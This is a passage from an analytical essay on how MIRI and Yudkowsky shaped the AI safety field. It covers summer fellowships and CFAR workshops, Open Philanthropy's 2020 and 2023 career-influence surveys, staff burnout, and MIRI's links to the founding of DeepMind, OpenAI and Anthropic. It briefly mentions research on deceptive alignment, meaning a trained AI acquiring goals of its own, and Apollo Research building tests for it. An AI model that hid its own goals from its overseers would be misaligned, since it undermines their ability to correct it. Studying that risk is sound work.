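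Seven of the nine accounts Bergal collected don't mention Yudkowsky's writing. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, started with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which someone gave him in his first week at university. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, started with *The Precipice*. Bergal chose people who had begun in the last five years and admits to some cherry-picking, so the accounts can't be used to estimate what share of people came to the field through Yudkowsky's writing. They are more useful for showing how many separate influences a typical career needed.

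### Fellowships, workshops and grants

MIRI designed its programmes for people already interested, and the longest-running was a summer fellowship that it held with CFAR. According to CFAR and MIRI's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* (2019), fellows would get CFAR's training in reasoning, an overview of how MIRI saw the problem, and several days of research alongside MIRI staff. That was the programme's fifth year, and CFAR's *August Newsletter* reports 31 fellows. MIRI (2018) reported more than 170 applications for 30 places, up from 50 for 20 places the year before.

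Evan Hubinger's career is the best evidence that the programmes worked. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment* (2020), he says he read the Sequences around the end of high school and later ran the effective altruism club at Harvey Mudd College. At a conference he met people from MIRI, who invited him to a programming internship. During the internship he went to the summer fellows programme, where people were discussing the idea that a trained AI might acquire a goal of its own. He and other participants studied the idea and wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the paper on inner and deceptive alignment.

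The paper led to an internship for Hubinger with Paul Christiano at OpenAI, after which he joined MIRI. He has since moved to Anthropic. The paper would probably not have been the same without the summer programme, where he came across the idea and met his collaborators. He still seems to have thought independently of MIRI. By 2020 he described his view as "pretty distinct" from that of many colleagues there, because he was working on how to align systems built with existing methods, an approach many of them thought very unlikely to succeed.

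In 2018 MIRI and CFAR started a workshop series called AI Risk for Computer Scientists. Participants spent four days in Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco, with about half the material on reasoning and half on alignment. The workshops were free, and the organisers covered travel from anywhere in the world. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* says that the workshops drew participants largely from communities whose thinking styles seemed to suit the problem, such as functional programmers, who build software out of mathematical functions. Edward Kmett, a well-known functional programmer whom MIRI hired in 2018, went to eight or more of the workshops, partly to learn which ways of talking about AI risk worked on people like him.

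MIRI also told people who wanted to work on agent foundations to join discussions on LessWrong or at a MIRIx group, a local meeting for people interested in its problems. It generally hired from among those it got to know there or at the summer programme. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reports nine research interns that year, who stayed for about two and a half months each and cost around $170,000 in total. MIRI also used money from Open Philanthropy to give two people a total of $54,000 so they could take time off to retrain. One of them, Carroll Wainwright, became a research scientist at Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and researchers together.

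### How many recruits the programmes produced

By spring 2019, MIRI had hired one person from the 2018 workshops full-time and taken on four as interns. It thought that about ten more had a good chance of joining within a year. By December 2019 it had hired six workshop graduates in all.

CFAR (2019) counted twelve workshop graduates who had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, some of them at OpenAI and at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. CFAR thought the workshops had played a real part in nine of the twelve cases. Three of the twelve had already left such work. The organisers were running about nine workshops a year with around 15 participants each, so perhaps 250 people had attended. If so, about one in twenty attendees moved into the field, and about one in thirty did so partly because of the workshops.

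CFAR also counted 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, Bostrom's institute, Russell's centre in Berkeley, and the alignment teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 had been to some kind of CFAR workshop. CFAR believed that workshops had helped bring about at least 15 of the 66 careers, which would be more than a fifth.

There are reasons to discount these figures somewhat. CFAR published them in a fundraising appeal, and the 66 include MIRI's own staff, whom MIRI often recruited through these same events. A programme that rejects most applicants will also have impressive alumni even if it teaches them nothing. The main difficulty, which CFAR acknowledged, is that neither it nor its participants could say with much confidence what the participants would have done otherwise.

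CFAR also said that its work had disproportionately benefited MIRI's research, and that anyone who thought little of that research should think less of CFAR's impact. This caveat is serious because in 2018 MIRI was hiring mainly for the private research that Soares described two years later as having largely failed. If the recruits had stayed at MIRI and done nothing else, the workshops would have achieved little.

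Buck Shlegeris, who handled much of MIRI's recruiting, now runs Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. Adam Kaufman, who works there, thinks he owes his job to a conversation with Shlegeris in a hot tub at a student retreat. Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research after concluding that deceptive alignment was the biggest problem and that nobody was building tests for it. Hubinger, his mentor on MATS, encouraged him. Hubinger and his co-authors had developed the idea of deceptive alignment out of a MIRI summer programme, so MIRI's programme helped to inspire a new organisation several years later, though more people share the credit for such indirect effects. Hobbhahn says that Apollo would not exist without MATS, and he does not mention MIRI.

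### The organisations MIRI helped to start

MIRI gave early support to CFAR and to SPARC, the summer programme for gifted teenagers. CFAR ran ESPR, the programme that Nanda attended, until ESPR became independent in 2019. From 2015 to 2018, most of CFAR's work was not aimed at supplying MIRI with people, but it ran some programmes for that purpose, and its staff looked for people who might suit MIRI at ordinary workshops. In 2018 and 2019, about half of CFAR's workshop output went into recruiting and training people for technical safety research.

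MIRI also sponsored AI Impacts, a small group that studies how AI is likely to develop. Bergal worked there in 2019, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. She is now on a team of 11 that gave away more than $150 million in 2025 to bring people into work on catastrophic risks. Nothing in her post suggests that AI Impacts led to this job, and she could probably have got it another way. But in a field this small, even a minor project can employ someone who later helps decide where a lot of money goes.

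### The 2020 survey

Open Philanthropy wanted to know which efforts to bring people into "longtermist" work had succeeded, so that it could fund more of them. Such work aims to improve the far future, and mostly means reducing risks from AI and pandemics or recruiting others to do so. Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people who were doing this work or considering it. It invited 242 people, and 217 replied. They received $200 or a donation to a charity of their choice for answering, which probably took most of them about three hours.

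Open Philanthropy asked each person to rate 34 possible influences, including organisations, books, blogs and discussion groups. Respondents could say that an influence had slightly helped them to have a positive impact on the world (1 point), helped (3 points) or helped a lot (10 points), or that it had hindered them to the same degrees (−1, −3 and −10 points). To stop people from being too generous, Open Philanthropy let them use each of the two extreme answers no more than three times. If someone ticked more than one answer for an influence, it averaged the points, so "slightly hindered" and "helped" scored 1 point.

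It also gave every respondent a weight, a rough guess at how much good their career would do. Write $w_r$ for the weight of respondent $r$ and $s_{ri}$ for the points that respondent gave influence $i$. The influence's weighted points, and its share of the total, are then

$$P_i = \sum_r w_r\, s_{ri}, \qquad \text{share}_i = \frac{P_i}{\sum_j P_j}.$$

If a respondent with a weight of 50 says a book helped a lot and another with a weight of 10 says it hindered them, the book gets 50 × 10 − 10 × 3 = 470 points. In the unweighted version, it gets 10 − 3 = 7.

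Open Philanthropy used three other measures. It counted how often people named something among the most important factors in their lives, how often they mentioned it at all, and how often they picked it as one of their top three from the list. It recommended giving the four measures about equal weight.

Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* lists Yudkowsky's works among the seven influences that did well across the measures. The others were 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), local and university effective altruism groups, Bostrom's institute, Bostrom's works, and the philosopher Peter Singer's works. CFAR, LessWrong and OpenAI were in a second group that did as well on some measures but worse on others. Open Philanthropy had asked people to keep LessWrong separate from Yudkowsky's own writing, so LessWrong's score should mostly reflect what other people wrote and built there.

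MIRI was also on the list but is in neither group, partly because of how Open Philanthropy counted MIRI and CFAR's joint programmes. When someone named the computer science workshops or the summer fellowship in their own words, Open Philanthropy credited each organisation with half a mention, a split that Anna Salamon of CFAR had recommended. This seems reasonable for events that both organisations staffed, but it means MIRI's score understates how many people its programmes reached.

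No influence got more than 10% of the points, and the best did about 40 times as well as the worst. Before the survey, Open Philanthropy had thought it plausible that a few efforts would be more than 100 times as effective as the others. This more even result is evidence against the idea that a single writer or institute created the field, at least for the people who answered.

### The 2023 survey

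Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023, and Bergal published some of the results in March 2026. One question asked people to list, without prompting, the four biggest influences on their current career path, which could be anything, including a partner or their own curiosity. The table shows some of the 329 respondents' answers. The last column gives each influence's share of the credit, assuming that everyone listed four and that each counts for a quarter of that person's career.

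| Influence | People who named it | Share of respondents | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% | 6.2% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% | 5.0% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% | 2.9% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% | 2.8% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% | 1.3% |
| Singer's writing | 14 | 4% | 1.1% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% | 0.9% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% | 0.9% |
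| ESPR | 7 | 2% | 0.5% |

Yudkowsky's writing got 37 mentions out of a possible 1,316 (four from each of 329 respondents), or about 2.8%. Even an influence that every respondent named would get only 25%. Yudkowsky did more than twice as well as any other author, including MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, and three times as well as Bostrom.

Between 11% and 15% of respondents put Yudkowsky's writing or LessWrong, the forum that grew out of it, in their top four. Yudkowsky was named by 37 people and LessWrong by 12, but some may have named both, so the total is between 37 and 49 people. Overlap doesn't affect the count of mentions, and the two together make up about 3.7% of the credit.

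MIRI and CFAR are both missing from the published table, whose smallest entries have five mentions each. Bergal does not say that the table includes everything with at least five, so MIRI's number could be anywhere from zero to slightly more than five, but it is very unlikely to be close to 37. By 2023 MIRI had not held a workshop for computer scientists in three years, and this survey mostly covered what influenced people between 2020 and 2022.

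### How far to trust the surveys

Both surveys probably understate how much Yudkowsky and MIRI did to create the field. Most of the effects that people reported in 2020 had happened between 2015 and 2018. Open Philanthropy wanted to evaluate recent work, so it looked for people whose promise had become clear since mid-2017. It was therefore unlikely to invite anyone who read the Sequences in 2008 and was an established researcher by 2015. In those earlier years there were hardly any university groups and 80,000 Hours did not exist yet, so Yudkowsky's share of recruits must have been a good deal larger, though there were far fewer recruits in total.

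The surveys also included people working on pandemics or recruitment, who had less reason to name a writer whose main subject was AI.

Other biases make every influence look better than it was. Open Philanthropy surveyed people who had gone into the work or seemed likely to, so it heard almost nothing from anyone who had read Yudkowsky and lost interest. It found its respondents through its own contacts. For the 2020 survey, advisers were supposed to recommend only people they valued keeping in the field more than a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation. Some of the advisers worked for organisations on the list. In 2023, some respondents came through groups that did recruiting themselves, and Bergal warns that people may have thought of such groups because they knew who was asking.

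People are also not very good at explaining their own careers. In a sample of 50 answers from 2020, Open Philanthropy found that about 20% of respondents had named one organisation, book or group as a top factor in their lives, then ranked a different one above it when choosing from a list. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when people chose from the list, but 13th or 15th when they answered unprompted. The unprompted answers therefore look more trustworthy, and Yudkowsky's writing did well in those too.

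A list of four influences also doesn't show what led to each one. A student who credits a university group may have joined it because its organiser had read the Sequences, as Hubinger had when he ran the club at Harvey Mudd. Someone else may credit *Superintelligence*, which drew on MIRI's work. Neither answer would count as a mention of Yudkowsky or MIRI. But effective altruism had its own writers and its own reasons to worry about the future, and its student groups would surely have existed without MIRI.

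Together, the surveys are fairly good evidence that Yudkowsky was the most important single writer for people who entered this kind of work between about 2015 and 2022, and that several institutions mattered more than he did. They are weak evidence about how many of those people would be doing something else if he had never written, because nobody surveyed a comparison group, which would be hard to find.

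### What it cost

Of the 34 influences in the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy classed ten as "rationalist", meaning they belonged to the community around LessWrong or were close to it. Respondents were more likely to say that they disliked these ten than the other influences, and more likely to say that the contact had left them worse off. Some rationalist items did very well, though, and the least-liked item, which only 17% of those with an opinion felt positively about, was not one of the ten. Reports of actual harm made up less than a tenth of the points for all but a few influences.

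Open Philanthropy mostly surveyed people who had stayed in the field, so it probably missed those with the worst experiences. Personal accounts fill some of the gap, but the people who write them are no more typical than survey respondents.

Arthur, a French programmer who hoped for an internship at MIRI, went to a workshop for computer scientists. In *AIRCS Workshop*, he complained that it was both a training course and a job interview. In one exercise, as he understood it, participants had to be as honest as possible about their feelings, and he had to do this among people who were deciding whether to hire him. Half a week later, MIRI turned him down. He said the rejection had probably affected how he wrote about the workshop, if only because an intern would have felt less free to describe it. He also said he had appreciated the workshop overall.

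MIRI's recruiter replied that Arthur had misunderstood the exercise and some of what people told him. But he agreed that the workshop had settled the decision and that mixing the two purposes was awkward, and he wished he knew how to do it better. Salamon wrote that she and her colleagues kept making small changes in response to complaints like his. Another commenter thought that Arthur had felt the strain more than most, but that the same thing happened at many social events in the Bay Area, where people are often relaxing with someone who might employ or fund them. The replies are fairly frank and mostly confirm Arthur's main point, that MIRI wanted to get to know people well before hiring them and did so in a setting where they could not easily tell when they were being judged.

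The subject could also be distressing. Arthur came away thinking that there was a rule against discussing AI risk in detail with people who had not asked about it, because many panic once they take it seriously. Salamon replied that this was her own habit, with exceptions, and not a rule of the workshop. She tried to let people take in a difficult topic at their own pace. An organisation that recruits by telling people that everyone may die has to expect some of them to take it badly, and Salamon at least had clearly thought about this.

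Of the 13 long-term employees who had left CFAR by the end of 2019, five said that burnout was a substantial reason. Staff spent about a third of their working days at workshops, where they worked nearly every waking hour. One reader suggested hiring more people to handle logistics. A former employee, who had taken over from a burnt-out colleague and left "fairly burnt" after three years, replied that logistics had little to do with the burnout. Another reader thought that repeated burnout usually pointed to a problem with an organisation's culture. CFAR's executive director added a note of agreement to the discussion. For 2020, CFAR was considering giving everyone a month off after every three months of work. It had also tightened its policies on hiring, admissions and conduct after investigating mistakes it had made over one person.

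In October 2021 Jessica Taylor, who had worked on logical induction and reflective oracles at MIRI, published a critical account called *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. She wrote it after Zoe Curzi described her time at Leverage, another Bay Area organisation. Taylor's account is a different kind of evidence from Arthur's, because Taylor had been a researcher at MIRI, while Arthur was a disappointed applicant.

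Bergal accepts that recruitment can do harm by spreading distorted versions of the ideas, alienating people who might have been sympathetic, and giving power to people who make the field worse. She mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and convicted fraudster who was a major donor to effective altruism. Her best guess is that the good has greatly outweighed the harm, though she offers no figures for the harm. Some readers replied that the largest harm might come from successful recruits who ended up helping to build more powerful AI.

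## MIRI's part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Some of the people MIRI influenced most never applied to its programmes. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who knew MIRI or its ideas early on, but it is harder to establish what effect this had. The best evidence is a participant's own account, although founders tend to tell flattering stories about how they began. Reports by journalists who interviewed the people involved are the next best. Some supposed links are only inferred from who knew whom, and when.

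### DeepMind's founders and the Singularity Summit

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. Of the three, Legg had the interests closest to MIRI's, but he credits Ray Kurzweil with starting them. Legg told TIME that he came to see a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* while working as a software engineer. Kurzweil later backed MIRI, but he published the book in 1999, the year before MIRI was founded.

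Legg went back to university in 2003 because of that forecast. He wrote a thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence" under Marcus Hutter, whose AIXI model later became the starting point for MIRI's mathematics. Hutter's influence on MIRI is therefore clearer than any technical influence MIRI had on Legg.

According to TED AI's speaker biography, *Shane Legg*, the thesis won him the Canadian Singularity Institute research prize. The prize suggests that people connected with the institute admired his work, but it cannot explain why he did it. Another possible link is Ben Goertzel, Legg's former boss, who helped him popularise the term AGI. Shapira says in *Dr. Ben Goertzel vs. Liron Shapira* that the Singularity Institute sponsored some of Goertzel's early AGI work. This connects Legg to MIRI only through an acquaintance, which is weak grounds for crediting MIRI with anything he did.

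Legg took the danger seriously. He raised it with job applicants to see how they reacted, led DeepMind's technical work on AGI safety, and gave an interview to LessWrong in 2011. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise et al., 2023), a New York Times feature based on conversations with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs, reports that all three founders had a connection to Yudkowsky. It is reasonable to infer that Yudkowsky's arguments affected how Legg thought about risk, but in his own account, Legg does not credit MIRI for his interest in AGI.

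Legg met Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), a summary of an interview with Hassabis's biographer, says they met at a lecture on AI safety. If that is right, they shared an interest in AI safety before MIRI helped their company.

Both men then spoke at MIRI's Singularity Summit in 2010. Legg's talk was about universal measures of intelligence, and Hassabis proposed combining neuroscience with machine learning as a new approach to AGI. The LessWrong post *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists their talks alongside those of Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar, then MIRI's president. DeepMind recommends Hassabis's Summit talk to listeners on its page for a podcast interview with him, *Demis Hassabis*. Few people were interested in AI in 2010, so a conference where speakers could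 propose building AGI without embarrassment was useful to anyone starting an AGI company.

### The introduction to Peter Thiel

Metz and colleagues report that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel, then one of MIRI's main donors. Hassabis met Thiel at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco town house. Hassabis had once been the second-best chess player in the world under 14, and he knew that Thiel loved the game. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he said. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) reports that he opened the conversation by saying that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, even though the two pieces are worth the same. Thiel agreed to see him and his co-founders the next day. Thiel and his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, then made DeepMind's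 first major investment, £1.4 million (about $2.25 million at the time).

LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, gives a slightly different account: Hassabis met Thiel at the annual conference that Yudkowsky hosted and Thiel funded. The two accounts are compatible if the party took place around the conference, and in both, Hassabis reached Thiel through MIRI's circle.

This introduction is the best-supported case of MIRI helping to start one of the three companies, though it still depends on journalists' accounts. Hassabis has described the preparation, the chess and the pitch himself, but his remarks quoted in Business Insider and the New York Times do not mention Yudkowsky. In a 2017 talk he recalled a different obstacle, which was that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and the founders had to convince him that there were good reasons to be in London.

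Yudkowsky got Hassabis a hearing with Thiel, but other people made the case for investing. Shortform (2026), summarising another interview with Mallaby, credits the Founders Fund partner Luke Nosek with championing the investment when most people saw AI as a dead end. Hassabis spent a year preparing for the conversation with Thiel, so he would probably have found another way to have it. But it is not obvious which other investor he could have gone to. Thiel was already funding much of MIRI's work (his foundation had given it $1.6 million by 2018), so he needed less convincing than most that AGI was worth thinking about.

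Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and too mainstream for him, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography. The post quotes Mallaby's judgment that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", although he shared the belief that a single careful project offered the best chance of safe AI. MIRI should therefore get some credit or blame for DeepMind's first money, but much less for Hassabis's ideas.

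### Jaan Tallinn's path from reader to investor

Yudkowsky's influence on Jaan Tallinn is much better documented, because Tallinn has described it himself. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, Tallinn had sold his shares in Skype and was looking for something to do when he came across Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 2007. He wrote a program to collect more than 1,000 of Yudkowsky's essays and posts, put them in order and format them for his phone. It took him most of a year to read them.

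Tallinn then emailed Yudkowsky to say that preparing for AI smarter than people was one of humanity's top tasks. They met in March 2009 at a Panera Bread near San Francisco airport and talked for four hours. Tallinn gave the institute $5,000 afterwards and more than $600,000 over the next nine years. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat*, he says he was persuaded most by the idea that an AI could repeatedly improve itself. This was Good's "intelligence explosion", but Tallinn learned of it from Yudkowsky's posts on the blog Overcoming Bias and thought Yudkowsky had argued it very clearly.

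Tallinn went on to persuade other people. He says that the philosopher Huw Price had heard the arguments about threats to humanity many times, but began to take them seriously only when someone known for practical software work did. Tallinn and Price then founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the astronomer Martin Rees, and Tallinn contributed nearly $200,000 at the start. By 2018 he was giving money to 11 organisations with different approaches to AI safety. MIRI has a strong claim to some of the credit for this giving, because Tallinn himself traces his concern to MIRI.

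Tallinn also invested in AI companies. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) quotes him as wanting to "displace money that doesn't care". His fund joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds, but not its first, and ended up with about 1% of the company. He has corrected accounts that describe him, along with Thiel, as having funded DeepMind from its beginning.

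Tallinn also sat on DeepMind's board, which gave him more say than an investor with such a small stake would usually have. SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn* lists him as a former investor director. When Google and Facebook tried to buy the company, its founders set two conditions: nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee any AGI. According to Metz and colleagues, Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions, so they sold to Google for $650 million.

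Any link between those conditions and MIRI through Tallinn or Legg is an inference. Suleyman pushed hardest for an ethics and safety board, according to *Book review*, and he was mainly worried about other dangers from AI, such as lost jobs. Mallaby also told TBPN that Hassabis had since slipped on the military commitment.

### How Elon Musk came to OpenAI

Musk's worry about AI goes back at least to a conversation with Hassabis. Metz and colleagues report that the two met in about 2012, at a conference organised by Thiel's fund, and later had lunch at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk said he wanted to settle Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis said the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

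Nick Bostrom probably strengthened Musk's worry about AI. In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter. The book drew on MIRI's work, so MIRI's ideas may also have reached Musk through it. Bostrom cannot have been the original source of Musk's concern, because Musk had by then known about the danger for around two years and had tried to buy DeepMind early that year, reportedly to safeguard it for humanity.

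Musk gives a simpler explanation for OpenAI's founding. In 2024 he sued the company, accusing it of betraying its founding purpose as a charity, and the case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist,'" he testified, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. Page, a co-founder of Google, had apparently told him that it would be fine if AI wiped out all humans so long as the AI survived. Musk wanted the opposite of Google, and decided that meant an open-source nonprofit.

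Musk gave this account under oath, but there are reasons to be careful with it. He had told the story many times before, as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) points out, and it suited his case to show that he had acted to protect humanity. It also oversimplifies a messy process. Metz and colleagues, who interviewed two of the guests, place the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. But Jacobs, in *Musk vs. OpenAI trial begins*, describes emails from early 2015 in which Musk and Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, were already discussing a nonprofit so that the technology would belong "to the world". If these dates are right, the insult strengthened a plan the two men were already discussing.

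Other evidence at the trial also centred on Google. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Musk and Altman had agreed in 2015 to build AI more responsibly and safely than the companies that Page, Sergey Brin and Mark Zuckerberg controlled. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict was about what OpenAI owed Musk, so it does not settle who inspired the founders.

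In Mallaby's account, Musk had a less noble motive. He was still bitter in 2015 that DeepMind had rejected his bid. That August, DeepMind's new ethics board held its first meeting beside Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk attended, as did Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder who later sat on OpenAI's board. OpenAI launched before the end of the year, and Hassabis came to feel that the two men had listened to DeepMind's plans in order to double-cross him.

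Whichever motive was strongest, Musk was reacting to DeepMind and to Google's ownership of it. A chain of events therefore links MIRI to OpenAI: Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, Hassabis met Musk through Thiel's fund and alarmed him, and Musk lost DeepMind to Google and helped to start a rival. Journalists have reported each step, but nobody has shown that each depended on the one before. Thiel's fund had also invested in SpaceX, so Hassabis and Musk could have met without Yudkowsky's help. MIRI's share of the responsibility for OpenAI's founding also gets smaller with each step.

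### Altman's post about Yudkowsky

Altman made a more direct claim on 3 February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". He added that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

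Many people took the post as a taunt. Yudkowsky believed that AGI would probably kill everyone, so praising him for bringing it closer was almost an accusation. He had also taken the founding of OpenAI very badly. Digital Wala India's *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) reports that he said on a podcast that he had cried alone late at night and thought, "We will not rise above." The article compares Altman's post to rubbing salt in a wound. Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter, reproduced the post and presented it as part of a feud between the two men.

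Altman's remark was a taunt, but it would have had little force if it had no basis. He marked the ranking as his opinion and stated the rest as fact. His claim about DeepMind fits what Metz and colleagues reported ten months later, although he had no part in that deal and may have been repeating what he had heard. He did help found OpenAI, so he is a first-hand witness on that subject. He also took MIRI seriously enough to send Nate Soares of MIRI a draft of "Planning for AGI and beyond", which OpenAI published later that month. Soares gives his remarks in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*.

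Altman took the danger of AI seriously before OpenAI existed. In early 2015 he published two blog posts, the first on why people should fear machine intelligence and the second on what to do about it. The LessWrong post *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* reprints them as some of the clearest statements of the danger by anyone at an AGI company. That year he also said that AI would "most likely" lead to the end of the world, according to The New York Times' *What Elon Musk's legal clash with Sam Altman is really about*. MIRI had been making this argument for over a decade, and Altman quite plausibly got at least some of it from Yudkowsky.

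The word "critical" is harder to accept. It could mean that the founders would not have started OpenAI without Yudkowsky, or only that his arguments came up when they were deciding. Altman did not explain which, and he was writing more than seven years later about a man who was publicly attacking his work. In emails from the founding period, he had called Musk the "main inspiration" for discussions about how to govern OpenAI. That claim was narrower, but he made it to a donor he needed, which suggests that whom Altman credits depends on whom he is talking to.

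Later writers have repeated Altman's post without adding much to it. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* quotes "critical in the decision" as evidence of Yudkowsky's importance, and *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025) uses the Nobel remark as evidence against him. Both rely on Altman, so they and the post should count as one source. The post is good evidence that Yudkowsky's writing interested some of OpenAI's founders in AGI, but weak evidence that OpenAI would not have existed without him.

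### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed MIRI's strategy with its leaders more than seven years before he helped found the company. Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, attended MIRI's strategy meeting of 27 October 2013 with Yudkowsky, Luke Muehlhauser, Holden Karnofsky and Jacob Steinhardt (MIRI, 2014). Because MIRI recorded and published the conversation, it is the best-documented contact between MIRI and a founder of DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

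Amodei came to the meeting as a critic of MIRI. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, Karnofsky opened by saying that he often talked with Amodei and Steinhardt about things MIRI was doing, and that they would agree it was "a bad strategy". Amodei and Chris Olah, another future co-founder of Anthropic, later advised Open Philanthropy on its unflattering 2016 review of MIRI. They belonged to the same small community of effective altruists, funders and researchers as MIRI and took the same danger seriously, but they were not MIRI's followers.

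MIRI may have influenced Amodei partly by giving him something to disagree with. Someone who accepts that AGI is dangerous, but thinks the main organisation working on the danger has a bad plan, has a reason to try a different one, such as building the technology carefully themselves. This is speculation, and Amodei could have reached the same position through effective altruism or his own research.

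A dispute inside OpenAI pushed him to leave. Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI's biggest breakup* mentions that he led safety work there. He also led the development of large language models, including GPT-3. Metz and colleagues report that he thought OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft was making it too commercial. He and other researchers went to the board to try to push Altman out, and left when they failed. In 2021 about 15 of them started Anthropic, which they meant to run with very tight controls. Semafor's sources say the founders thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety. No one has reported that MIRI had a part in any of these events.

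MIRI's clearest practical contribution to Anthropic was again an introduction to an investor. Semafor reports that Tallinn met Amodei, along with many others in the industry, through MIRI. The two met regularly while Amodei was at OpenAI, where Tallinn had offered to fund safety research. When Tallinn heard that Amodei was leaving to start his own company, he got in touch immediately, and he later led Anthropic's first large fundraising round, which raised $124 million.

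Tallinn did not want a board seat for himself, but he argued for giving one to Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, because he wanted someone to represent his worries. Tallinn, who led the round, had learned those worries from Yudkowsky's essays and had met Anthropic's chief executive through MIRI. A team that had built GPT-3 could surely have found other investors, so these connections do not show that Anthropic needed Tallinn's money in particular. But he was not only trying to make a profit, and he may have accepted restrictions that other investors would have resisted.

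Tallinn had mixed feelings about the investment. He thought it was great to have a company focused on safety, but he also called it "proliferation", because one more competitor might make everyone go faster. By April 2023 he still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious company he had seen, but he was no longer sure that anyone should be doing such work.

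## Whether this influence sped up the race to build advanced AI

Critics can argue that MIRI's success with founders and investors sped up the race to build advanced AI. In this account, Yudkowsky and MIRI made AGI seem near and important by warning that it would matter more than anything else. This attracted ambitious founders and the money they needed. The founders started rival companies, whose competition brought powerful AI closer. If every step is right, MIRI helped create the danger it has warned about for two decades.

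### Who makes the charge

Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who writes about human extinction, argues in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) that Yudkowsky and people around him helped drive the race to build AGI. Torres doubts that anyone has promoted the idea of AGI more than Yudkowsky, and points to the Singularity Summit, LessWrong and SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky created in 2001. SL4's advertised topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the point at which AI starts to redesign itself. Shane Legg wrote on the list years before he co-founded DeepMind. Torres also points to Jaan Tallinn, a reader of Yudkowsky who put $25 million into Anthropic. Torres finds it plausible that without people like these there would be no AGI race today.

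The mailing list dates from the years when Yudkowsky still wanted AI to come sooner, so any speedup in that period would have been intended, and only later would it have been a side effect.

Torres has also made a broader objection with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. They think nobody should try to build a machine that can do everything, because engineers can't properly test a system for safety if it has no defined task. On this view, MIRI's mistake was to take AGI seriously as a goal.

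Some effective altruists now accept a version of the charge. henryaj's post *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* compares people who worried about AI to virologists who were right that viruses are dangerous, but whose experiments may have started a pandemic. The post is about effective altruists in general, so even if its argument is right, MIRI would bear only part of the blame.

According to the quotation site Quotewise, Yudkowsky said that a conference about the risk of an AI disaster led to OpenAI, which he called "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". He thought its founders wanted to open everything up because they feared that a secret elite would get hold of AI. In his view, the real problem was that nobody knew how to build it. He seems to mean the early 2015 conference that also changed Holden Karnofsky's mind. If so, the same meeting helped to bring a large funder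 into AI safety and, by Yudkowsky's account, produced OpenAI.

Yudkowsky's regret is about what other people did with the warning. He doesn't say that he should have kept quiet, or that OpenAI would not exist if he had. In one online discussion, a critic wrote that by Yudkowsky's own admission he had mainly got people interested in AI and helped bring about OpenAI and DeepMind, which made things much worse by his own standards. Another participant vaguely remembered such remarks, but could recall only a tweet that blamed Elon Musk for wrecking a field in which everyone had been getting along. The evidence that Yudkowsky considers the founding of OpenAI a disaster is stronger than the evidence that he thinks he caused it.

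### Testing the chain

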